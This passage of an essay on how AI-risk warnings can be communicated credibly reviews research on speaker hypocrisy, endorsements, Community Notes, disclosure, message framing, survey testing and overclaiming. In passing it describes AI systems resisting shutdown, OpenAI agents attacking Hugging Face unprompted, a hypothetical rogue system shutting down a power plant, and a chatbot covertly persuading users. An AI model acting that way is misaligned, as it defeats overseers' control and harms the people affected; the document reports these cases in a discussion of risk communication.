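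Warnings from other speakers are harder to dispute. One from Nvidia's Jensen Huang would be remarkable. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has co-sponsored a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit to government testing, although the leader of his party calls the danger a hoax. Republicans can't easily dismiss him as a secret Democrat, though they may think he wants populist votes.

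Campaigners can abuse this effect by searching a hundred investors for the one who is frightened and putting him on stage. The audience hears him speak against his interest without learning that the other 99 aren't frightened. Opponents of climate policy have done the same with the occasional dissenting scientist. An honest introduction would mention that most people in the speaker's position disagree with him.

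### Warning about AI while building it

Climate researchers who fly to conferences face much the same charge of hypocrisy as AI companies. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) measured how much a researcher's high energy use at home reduces support for the policies he recommends. They asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher who advised the audience to save energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. In the scenario, someone then asked how much energy he used at home. Half the participants were told that he had a modest house and efficient appliances, and the rest that he had a large house, a high energy bill and no efficient appliances.

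On a scale from −1 to +1, the thrifty researcher's credibility averaged 0.51 and the wasteful one's 0.07. Part of this gap comes from how Attari and colleagues measured credibility, since one of their six questions was whether the researcher's behaviour matched his advice. But they also asked about his sincerity and the quality of his advice.

People were also less willing to support his policy, but the difference was much smaller. Support for five of the six policies was lower by roughly 0.2 points on a five-point scale, or about 5% of the scale's length, whereas credibility was lower by 22% of its scale. Support for renewable energy, the most popular policy, barely changed. Many participants evidently thought less of him but supported a carbon tax almost as much. However, the sample was more liberal than the country and may already have liked several of the policies.

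AI companies are in a worse position than the researcher in that his heating bill makes almost no difference to the climate, while Anthropic is building the technology it warns about. But they may be better off in having an explanation. The researcher gave no excuse, whereas Amodei argues that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful rivals. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the lost credibility such an explanation restores.

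Attari and colleagues tested whether a hypocritical researcher can regain credibility by changing his behavior. In a second experiment, with 1,772 people, some participants read that the researcher still flew all over the world to give talks, others that he had cut his flights to two a year, and others that he had given up flying. Whether he had cut back or stopped flying entirely, he had about as much credibility as researchers with low footprints in an earlier study.

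This offers Anthropic only limited encouragement after its training delay. Participants in the experiment read that the researcher had changed and that his emissions had fallen, whereas outsiders can't easily check what the delay involved. A temporary delay is also closer to skipping one conference than to giving up flying. Jacob Coxon, who left the industry's leading laboratories altogether, more closely resembles the reformed researcher.

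Campaigners outside the companies should expect the same attack. If a campaigner demands a halt to AI and drafts her leaflets with ChatGPT, a reporter will eventually ask her about it. She could stop using ChatGPT, or explain beforehand why she thinks she can use today's models and still oppose more powerful ones.

### When experts take sides

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested how this affected the journal's reputation. In the summer of 2021 he showed half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement and the other half an announcement about *Nature*'s new visual design.

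Trump supporters who read about the endorsement thought *Nature* was much less well informed, by 0.85 standard deviations, and less impartial, by 0.63. Biden supporters thought it was slightly better informed, by 0.11. If the two groups were the same size, average trust in the journal's knowledge would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations.

Zhang also offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Among Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement, 23% asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37% of those who hadn't. Those who had read about it also became a little less trusting of American scientists in general. The journal gained almost nothing from the endorsement, which had no clear effect on what either side thought of the candidates.

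The damage to *Nature* was greatest among Trump supporters who hadn't expected it to endorse anyone. This suggests that they learned something about the journal and weren't just reacting to a mention of Biden. An AI researcher with a reputation for neutrality therefore has more to lose from an endorsement than one whose politics are already known.

But distrust of the journal didn't spread to everything it published. Participants later read a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who knew about the endorsement were not significantly less likely to believe it. Zhang ran the experiment once, without a follow-up, so he couldn't tell how long the effects lasted.

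Endorsing a candidate is an extreme case. Zhang contrasts his results with an earlier experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. If the same is true of AI, a computer scientist can tell a Senate committee that developers should have to test their models for biological weapons risks without most listeners thinking worse of her, but she would take a much bigger risk by campaigning for the Democrat who wrote the bill requiring those tests.

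International evidence also suggests that the public tolerates scientists who advise on policy. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a five-point scale, and no country's average was low. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. About a quarter were neutral on such questions, which leaves roughly half in favour.

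Of those surveyed, 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but 57% thought most scientists were honest, 56% thought scientists cared about people's well-being, and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. An academic who warns about AI therefore has little need to recite her qualifications and may gain more by taking questions and admitting when a critic has a point.

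People are more enthusiastic about politicians who listen to scientists than about scientists who enter politics. *An anchor in troubled times*, which covers surveys in Germany, reports that 81% of respondents in April 2020 wanted political decisions about the coronavirus to be based on science. In September 2019, 56% had said the same about climate change. Germans were more divided on whether scientists should get involved in politics at all.

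These averages can mislead an American speaker. Cologna and colleagues found no reliable link between political orientation and trust in scientists in most countries, but in the United States liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did. Across the whole survey, conservatives and people on the right were also less supportive of scientists' involvement in policy. The respondents were thinking of scientists in general, including historians and doctors, and might be less receptive to a researcher employed by Google.

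### Community Notes

A platform can look for a statement that opponents accept, rather than a speaker everyone trusts. Community Notes, which X runs and Meta has copied, lets users write short explanations for misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and it appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

An ordinary vote wouldn't achieve this, because the larger side would always win. X instead fits a model to all the ratings, which in simplified form is:

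predicted rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The model infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, not from a stated party preference. Only the note's helpfulness score counts towards publication, and X's published rules have set the threshold at about 0.40.

Suppose the average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Of the 100 people who rate a note, the 90 on one side all find it helpful and the 10 on the other all find it unhelpful. The model can fit every rating by giving the note a slant of 0.5, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The note's helpfulness is therefore 0, and it stays hidden despite its 90% approval. If 95% of each side had found it helpful, slant would not help fit the ratings, so its helpfulness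 would be 0.45 and it would appear.

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, tested whether people trust community notes. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. Depending on the group, the misleading posts carried a bare flag from expert fact-checkers, a bare flag from other users, a full community note, or nothing. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 for the expert flags, 0.57 for the users' flags and 0.63 for the notes. Trump supporters trusted the notes less than Biden supporters did (0.58 compared with 0.68), but both groups trusted the notes more than the expert flags.

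The explanation seems to have made the difference, because people trusted a flag from fellow users, if anything, slightly less than one from experts. That is discouraging for campaigners who hope ordinary people will be believed just because they are ordinary. But Drolsbach and colleagues didn't test a full explanation signed by experts, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have done as well as the notes. They also used only notes that had already passed X's test, which were presumably among the best.

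The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes users had proposed on X had never appeared publicly. Those that do appear often arrive late. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts after the feature launched, and suspected that notes came too slowly to catch a post while it was spreading fastest. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* reports better results for posts that do receive a note. Both findings can be right if notes slow the posts they appear under but most misleading posts get no note in time. Professional fact-checkers aren't necessarily quicker, since a thorough investigation can take them days.

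On AI, notes could correct claims that readers can check. If someone posted that most Americans think AI leaders' warnings are marketing, a note could link to the Politico poll, which found otherwise. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* suggests that such a link would make raters more likely to find the note helpful. But no source can settle whether Evan Hubinger's estimate of the odds of human extinction is right. A note could accurately add that other researchers give much lower figures, or that nobody has a reliable way of calculating the odds. If his post had no note, that wouldn't mean raters had endorsed his estimate.

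Agreement between raters might also mean less on AI than on other subjects. The model is designed to find agreement between people who have disagreed in the past, and on X those disagreements have probably been mostly about party politics. Democrats and Republicans differ only modestly on whether AI companies want more power. Raters from both parties might therefore approve a note that was unfair to Anthropic, and it would appear even though people who work on AI would have split over it.

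Campaigners can apply the same principle without software. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Bannon and Rice are not AI researchers, so their signatures do little to show that the danger is real, but a partisan motive is hard to allege when the two come from opposing parties.

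### Admitting an interest first

Lawyers have long advised clients to reveal their own embarrassing facts before the other side does. In 1993 Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested this on mock jurors and found that damaging information, such as a defendant's earlier convictions, did less harm when the defence brought it up first. Disclosing first may also help an Anthropic researcher who owns shares in the company, because a listener who hears about the shares from a critic will wonder what else she left out.

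Admitting a conflict of interest is useful when the admission is specific enough for the audience to know which of the speaker's claims to check. She might say, "I own shares in Anthropic, and this rule would cost our smaller rivals more than it would cost us." The audience learns almost nothing if she says only, "I may have a conflict of interest."

But admitting an interest can make the speaker's advice worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar briefly and from a distance, and got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more if the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more if the guess was high suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when the guesser did.

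The guessers who knew were more sceptical, and guessed about $6 below the advice instead of about $3. But the advisers had added $4, so the guesses still rose, from about $17 to about $18. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate after warning the guessers, and may also have raised their figures to offset the scepticism they expected.

A researcher who has just declared her shares could also overstate the risk without noticing. If she thinks the risk of some disaster is 5% but expects a suspicious audience to halve whatever she says, she might say 10%. The audience can't know how much to take off. She can guard against this by writing down her estimate and her reasons before she decides what to disclose, and by asking someone with no stake in the company to check them.

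Removing a conflict of interest is better still. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later let advisers choose to avoid a conflict, and found that more of them did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it, which made their advice less biased. A researcher who sells her shares before she testifies has less to disclose, though people may still suspect her of wanting her old employer to do well.

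## Choosing which risk to put first, and testing the choice

A researcher who has declared or sold her shares in an AI company still has to choose which risk to talk about first. She could open her testimony with human extinction, a teenager who confided in a chatbot or a Chinese cyberattack, and ask for the same safety tests in each case. The risk she puts first is her frame. The table gives a rough judgement of six frames that are common in AI warnings.

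| Frame | What the speaker claims | Who is most receptive | Likely suspicion | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI could kill everyone | People who already worry about AI, and curious newcomers | The speaker is advertising AI's power | Smaller disasters, and anything a listener could do |
| Loss of control | AI systems could act against people's wishes and resist shutdown | People who have heard about a real incident | The speaker has watched too many films | People who misuse AI deliberately |
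| Misuse | Terrorists, criminals or governments could do great harm with AI | Older people and Trump voters, at least for weapons | "Safety" will grow into censorship | AI systems that do harm unprompted |
| Present harms | AI already costs jobs, hurts children and helps fraudsters | The widest audience | The speaker wants votes | More capable future systems |
| Corporate power | A few companies will control too much | People who think the economy is rigged | The speaker dislikes business | Dangers that would remain under public ownership |
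| National security | Rival countries could steal AI or attack with it | Republicans | The speaker wants subsidies or military contracts | Dangers that come from racing |

The same event can illustrate several risks. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates loss of control, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to do it. It also illustrates the risk of misuse, because a criminal could order similar agents to carry out an attack.

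### The extinction frame

In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and sorted the explanations given by the 31% who disagreed. The most common theme was "other priorities", followed by flat denial that AI would cause extinction (23%) and the view that AI was not a threat yet (22%). Smaller groups thought people would always control AI (9%), mentioned its benefits (9%) or thought it lacked the intelligence or feelings to do harm (5%). Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

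Many of the people with other priorities objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. A speaker could drop the comparison, although Rethink Priorities points out that it also conveys how serious a danger she means. To answer the "not yet" objection, she has to explain why preparation takes time, because many respondents apparently thought that if AI couldn't cause extinction today, nobody needed to worry about it today. Some of their examples are now out of date, such as that of one person who felt safe because Siri couldn't take dictation reliably.

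Suspicion of the people behind the statement was not among the themes, although its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This may be because the sentence names nobody. Perhaps listeners wonder about motives only when they know who is talking.

The research group AI Impacts compared ten arguments that AI is dangerous with a control in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. People estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one argument, rated how compelling it was and then gave their estimate again. Every argument, like the control, had an average rating between 2 and 3 out of 5. The appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. The arguments that did best were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as change happening too fast or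 people inventing catastrophic tools.

With about 45 people per argument, this ranking is rough, and AI Impacts calls the work "a casual little survey". But the result should worry campaigners, because the weakest argument was the one that depends most on epistemic authority, and they use that argument constantly in public.

The Harvard audience in March 2026 seems to have been easier to persuade, but the rise in their median estimate from 50% to 70% exaggerates the change. People chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few changed answers could move the median by a whole range. Of the 89 people in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. The average rose by only about 6 points. Two of the experts, or 20%, lowered their estimates.

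This audience was also unusual from the start, since AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. About 180 people attended, so half are missing from the results, and those who answered may have felt some pressure to give a higher number. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote both the book he was discussing and the paper about the survey. A comparison group at a talk on another subject would have shown how much answers change when people answer the same question twice in an evening.

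### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* complained that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for discussion of actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar* replies to the editorial at length. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons.

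They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, each time randomly assigning people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about present dangers such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing similar across groups.

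The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Only the first of these two rises was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect.

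One result fits the distraction theory. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms, if they happened, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third and largest experiment, it was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. The paper's title is a little stronger than these data support. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, concluding that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

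These results are ratings, and a person can rate every danger higher at once. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as confirmation that concern about one danger tends to add to concern about others. This is plausible for private opinions, so a speaker can mention extinction to a town meeting without much fear that her neighbours will stop caring about fraud. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

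### Jobs and children

Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* builds a campaign strategy on a similar preference. It was written by people who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and who want the public to demand AI regulation.

A survey in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health or existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last.

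This method is good at ranking messages because people can't call all of them important, but it can't show whether any of them works. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages and someone who would ignore them all could give identical answers. Nobody in the test had to sign anything, and there was no control group. In focus groups, the researchers found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to jobs with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

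The paper's abstract also overstates the result. It says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", and the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* repeats this claim. In the paper's results, existential risk was worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The authors' recommendations go well beyond their data. They argue that campaigners should first engage people on jobs and children, then turn that concern into support for audits, liability and safety testing, which would also help against catastrophes. They didn't test the second step, and they admit that a campaign might stall at parental controls. They partly attribute the failure of extinction messages to people's defences against reminders of death, but acknowledge having no direct evidence of this for AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues' much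 larger review of fear appeals found no support for such predictions.

Campaigners already use this approach. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms* offers candidates advice on five topics, including job losses and the effects of AI on children.

Messages about jobs may do well because the danger seems close, but in a March 2024 experiment, people who read that AI able to replace many workers was imminent were not significantly more worried than those who read that it was decades away. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes how Anil Menon and a colleague gave one group a forecast of 2026, another 2030 and a third 2060, while a fourth got no date.

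Specific events may matter more than dates. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and asked when AI companies should face major fines. Of the voters surveyed, 70% wanted fines if an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. People were about as ready to punish a company for a rogue system as for a present-day tragedy when the rogue system had done something they could picture. However, the question was about blame rather than what would make people act, and a power plant shutdown is far less severe than extinction.

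Vivid stories about individuals can also distract readers from the policy at issue. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers used AI to create personalised stories about the consequences of policies, such as cuts to science funding. The stories made distant risks feel closer. But in one study, 13% of answers about what had gone wrong mentioned focusing on the character's predicament rather than the policy. A campaigner who tells one family's story about a chatbot may leave readers thinking about the parents instead of the law.

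### Control, misuse, power and national security

Speakers who warn about loss of control often describe AI systems as wanting or deciding things. Critics think this exaggerates what the systems are, but it seems to make little difference to readers. Hou and colleagues gave 718 Americans articles about AI with or without human-like language. Across the two kinds of AI system tested, the wording had little or no effect on how far people thought humans might lose control. An article's content seems to matter more, as it did in Engagious' focus groups, where an account of a real attack was more effective than famous names. In the second round, the script also included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood.

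In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the misuse frame did best with Trump voters and the oldest groups, at least when the misuse involved weapons of mass destruction. Other kinds of misuse are more divisive. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that American outlets' coverage of malicious use varied with their political leaning. Left-leaning outlets, for example, reported that far-right sources in training data could lead AI to spread hate speech. A speaker who wants to discuss weapons would do better to leave hate speech out, because listing it alongside nerve agents gives conservative listeners a reason to think AI safety means censorship.

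Many people are ready to hear about corporate power. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 64% of Americans thought things were rigged for the elite, including 88% of Harris voters and 41% of Trump voters. When Toscano and Stone showed people anonymous quotations about AI, 44% agreed with one in which Josh Hawley, the Republican senator, accused AI of working to "install a rich and powerful elite". Only 32% agreed with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The most popular quotation, with 60%, was Pope Leo XIV's appeal to AI's builders to "cultivate moral discernment", in which he accused nobody. The corporate power frame can help a campaigner outside the industry, since it puts her on the listener's side against the companies, but it would be very awkward for Dario Amodei, who runs one of them.

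National security arguments appeal to fewer people than politicians seem to think. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. Jones (2026) reports a survey in which AI guardrails were more popular than beating China. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, voters had to choose, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

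This frame can also lead listeners to the opposite remedy, because someone who hears that China might win may reasonably conclude that America should speed up. Some conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that their country would restrain itself while nothing restrained China, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement. In an older experiment, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most messages about competition with China barely changed people's views, but one about the risks of an arms race reduced support for more U.S. investment in military AI by 27%. A speaker who uses the national security frame to argue for caution therefore needs to talk about the dangers of an arms race as well as the threat from China.

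Many of the 2026 studies came from organisations with an interest in the answer.

| Study | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|
| Engagious | No client named |
| Blue Rose Research | A polling firm that scored messages by how much they helped Democrats |
| Toscano and Stone | The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes blocking state AI laws |
| Jones | The Human Artistry Campaign, which includes artists whose work AI threatens |
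| Hou and colleagues | The US National Science Foundation and a South Korean ministry |

A sponsor's interest can influence which questions people hear and which answers get published, though it doesn't make a result false. Good survey design reduces this problem. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, another group with a stake in regulation, paired most policies with the strongest objection to them and framed several questions in more than one way. The 1,007 likely voters it surveyed still preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban.

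### Whether concrete frames avoid suspicion

Blue Rose Research's report led with jobs and the cost of living, and critics quickly accused it of being propaganda. The firm had analysed tests of more than 1,000 videos and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its example script opened with the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years.

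*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, called the report "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat". ITIF is right that the 75% figure has no credible basis and that describing the economy as rigged in a poll makes some answers more likely. Its complaint that Blue Rose buried a more balanced finding is weaker, because that finding appears on the same slide as the alarming one.

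So a concrete frame doesn't remove suspicion, though it may change which motive the listener suspects. Listeners may think that someone warning about extinction is selling AI, or that someone talking about jobs in an election year is after votes. Toscano and Stone tried to word their survey questions neutrally, but several respondents still complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. None of the framing experiments described here asked people what they thought the speaker's motive was, so they don't show which frame provokes the least suspicion.

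Blue Rose's script also changed the subject to economic security. It promised anyone who lost their job to AI a guaranteed job, health care and protection from losing their home, all paid for by companies and billionaires. None of these promises would require a company to test a model before releasing it. Voters who back the plan might reasonably think they have dealt with AI, even though the plan does nothing about loss of control.

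A speaker who mainly fears extinction can honestly open with harm to children if she thinks that harm is serious too. Listeners don't expect a speaker's first reason to be her most important one. But she misleads them if she calls a harm grave when she thinks it is minor, or lets them believe she took up the cause because of children when she didn't. Listeners use what they know of a speaker's reasons to judge her advice, so those who think a campaign is about children will expect it to end once children are safe.

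The approach also carries a practical risk because the strategy is public. An opponent can quote the advice in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that "engagement must begin with harms that people already perceive as relevant", and ask a campaigner whether her concern for children is sincere.

The best defence of the strategy is that people can support a rule for different reasons. In Engagious' first round, people backed all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. On this view, a campaigner and a worried parent can both support incident reporting without agreeing about superintelligence. That works only when the rule would help with the harm the parent has named. Incident reporting might help protect children from chatbots, but export controls on AI chips wouldn't.

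She can avoid most of these problems by giving both reasons:

> I worry most that people could lose control of much more capable AI systems. You may not share that worry, but the tests I am proposing would also look for chatbots that encourage children to hurt themselves.

Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning the larger danger wouldn't make listeners care less about the smaller one. She may lose some support by mentioning it, but a critic who looks up her other writing won't find that she has hidden anything.

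### Testing a draft

Suppose a campaigner has two drafts of a leaflet calling for safety tests, one that opens with extinction and one that opens with AI-assisted fraud. She should keep the speaker, the length and the proposed law the same in both. If she changes several things at once, as Engagious did between its rounds, she won't know which change mattered.

Interviews are a good way to start. The FrameWorks Institute tried out possible frames for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) in 50 short interviews in 2022 and another 50 in 2024. Fifty conversations can reveal that people misunderstand a phrase, but they can't measure how much a frame changes opinion.

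To measure that, the campaigner needs to randomly assign people to read one of the two drafts or a control article of similar length on an unrelated subject, such as railways. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from what they read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used this design on 111 AI experts, who read either a neutral text or one of several on AI safety. In the outreach project in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants said afterwards that they had become more concerned. This is weaker evidence, because people are poor judges of how much their own views have changed and may want to please whoever has just taught them.

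She should then ask separate questions about four things, because a draft can do well on one and badly on another.

| What to measure | A possible question |
|---|---|
| Belief | How likely do you think it is, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause this harm in the next ten years? |
| Imputed motive | Why do you think the writer wrote this? |
| Threat to freedom | Do you agree that the message tried to make a decision for you? |
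| Probability taken away | According to the writer, how likely is this harm, from 0 to 100%? |

The question about motives should come after the question about belief, because asking about motives can make people suspicious. People should answer the motives question in their own words first, and then pick as many motives as they like from a list.

Only the last question can show that a draft misinforms people. Suppose the leaflet quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate that the odds of human extinction within a decade are over 10%, and half its readers say the writer thinks extinction is more likely than not. Those readers have come away with a much higher number than the leaflet gives. The campaigner should rewrite the leaflet even if it is her most persuasive draft.

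She should also decide in advance how she will choose between the drafts. Suppose the extinction draft raises support for safety tests by 6 points and the fraud draft by 5, but 40% of readers think the writer of the extinction draft is selling something, compared with 20% for the fraud draft. If she measured only support, she would pick the extinction draft. A campaigner who expects to come back to the same audience next year should probably pick the fraud draft and accept the slightly smaller gain in support.

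### How many people a test needs

Suppose that 50% of people who read one version support the law, and the campaigner wants to be able to detect a rise to 55% among readers of the other. She wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. She also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of people she needs for each version is roughly:

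n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people in support, about 0.5, and d is the difference, 0.05. The 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The calculation is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per version.

| Difference to detect | People per version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
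| 2 points | about 9,800 |

With two drafts and a control, she would need about 4,700 people in total to detect differences of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gap between a draft's effects on Democrats and on Republicans would take four times as many people per version, or about 6,300, if each party made up half the sample.

Many published tests are much too small to detect differences that would matter to a campaign. The Oxford student Johanna had about 300 people in each of her four groups, enough to detect differences of about 11 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. She found no significant difference in support for a federal agency between the fearful, hopeful and mixed articles, but she could have missed a smaller difference that still mattered.

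Testing frames and speakers together divides the sample even further. Meijuan Zhang's *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) comes from an experiment with 635 Chinese adults that combined two kinds of AI risk, visible and invisible, with six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. That leaves about 53 people for each of the 12 combinations. The design is good, and such tests are rare outside the United States, but a campaigner would need a far larger sample to learn which source suits which risk.

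### Effects that fade and messages that cancel out

Online experiments pay people to read a whole message, which few people do with a leaflet. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) shows that results from a single session can be misleading. When people had one open conversation with an AI model that argued against their view of a universal basic income, their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations. Another group used a chatbot for eight weeks while it covertly worked in similar arguments. The researchers estimated that this would change the vote on the proposal by about 1 percentage point, with a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7. The second method was covert as well as slower, so the difference can't be attributed to fading alone. Still, a campaigner who finds a 5-point effect in a survey shouldn't expect the same effect at an election.

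She can check for fading by asking the same people again a week or a month later, without showing them the leaflet again. Some won't reply, so she has to start with more people. If 30% drop out, she needs about 2,240 per version to end with 1,570.

Real audiences also hear from the other side. When AI Impacts added counterarguments to its arguments for the danger, people apparently lowered their estimates of it instead of raising them. Engagious tested an optimistic script about AI alongside its warning, but it described the script's arguments as weak, and a real opponent such as David Sacks would make stronger ones.

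A campaigner can measure how a reply changes the effect of her warning by comparing four groups: one reads the warning, one reads the best reply she can find, one reads both and one reads neither. Suppose support for the law is 50% among people who read neither, 55% with the warning alone, 45% with the reply alone and 50% with both. The two messages cancel out, so a poll taken after the campaign would make her warning look as if it had achieved nothing. She should still publish it if she expects the reply to appear either way, because without the warning support would fall to 45%.

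## Stating the size of the risk without overclaiming

Testing a leaflet can show whether readers understood the number it gives, but not whether the number was right. Overclaiming, or stating a risk as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence justifies, may win support for a while. If the danger then fails to appear, listeners who remember the false alarm will expect more of them from anyone who sounds similar, and will give less weight even to warnings from people who never exaggerated.

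### GPT-2 as a false alarm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. The company published a small version and held back the full one, citing "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August. In November it released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

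OpenAI was fairly careful when it announced the GPT-2 delay, describing it as an experiment and admitting that the decision might be wrong. Headlines reduced this to an AI that was "too dangerous to release", and people remember that version. GPT-2 looks weak beside any current chatbot, so the story now works as a joke. Sceptics told it again in April 2026, when Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of the model's hacking abilities.

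Alexander draws the opposite lesson from those years. He recalls that Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, was "constantly insisting" that the company's work was too dangerous to release, and takes this as a sign that Amodei means what he says now. Both sides have a point, because someone can sincerely warn of a danger years too early.

The lack of misuse doesn't prove that OpenAI's nine-month delay was a mistake. A 10% chance of serious misuse might have justified the delay, even though the misuse would probably never have happened. But OpenAI published no estimate of that chance, so nobody can now tell whether it misjudged the danger or took a sensible precaution against an unlikely one.

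Amodei forecast in September 2026 that AI agents could take over the internet within a year. If the internet is still working in September 2027, critics will count this as a failed prediction and use it against people who never made it, even though a claim that something "could" happen isn't proved false when it doesn't happen. Amodei could have limited the damage by giving a probability and saying what he would conclude if the year passed without a takeover.

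### Taking apart a probability of doom

People who worry about AI often quote a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will end in catastrophe. To compare two such figures, a listener needs to know which event each one refers to, by what date, under what conditions, and how the speaker arrived at it.

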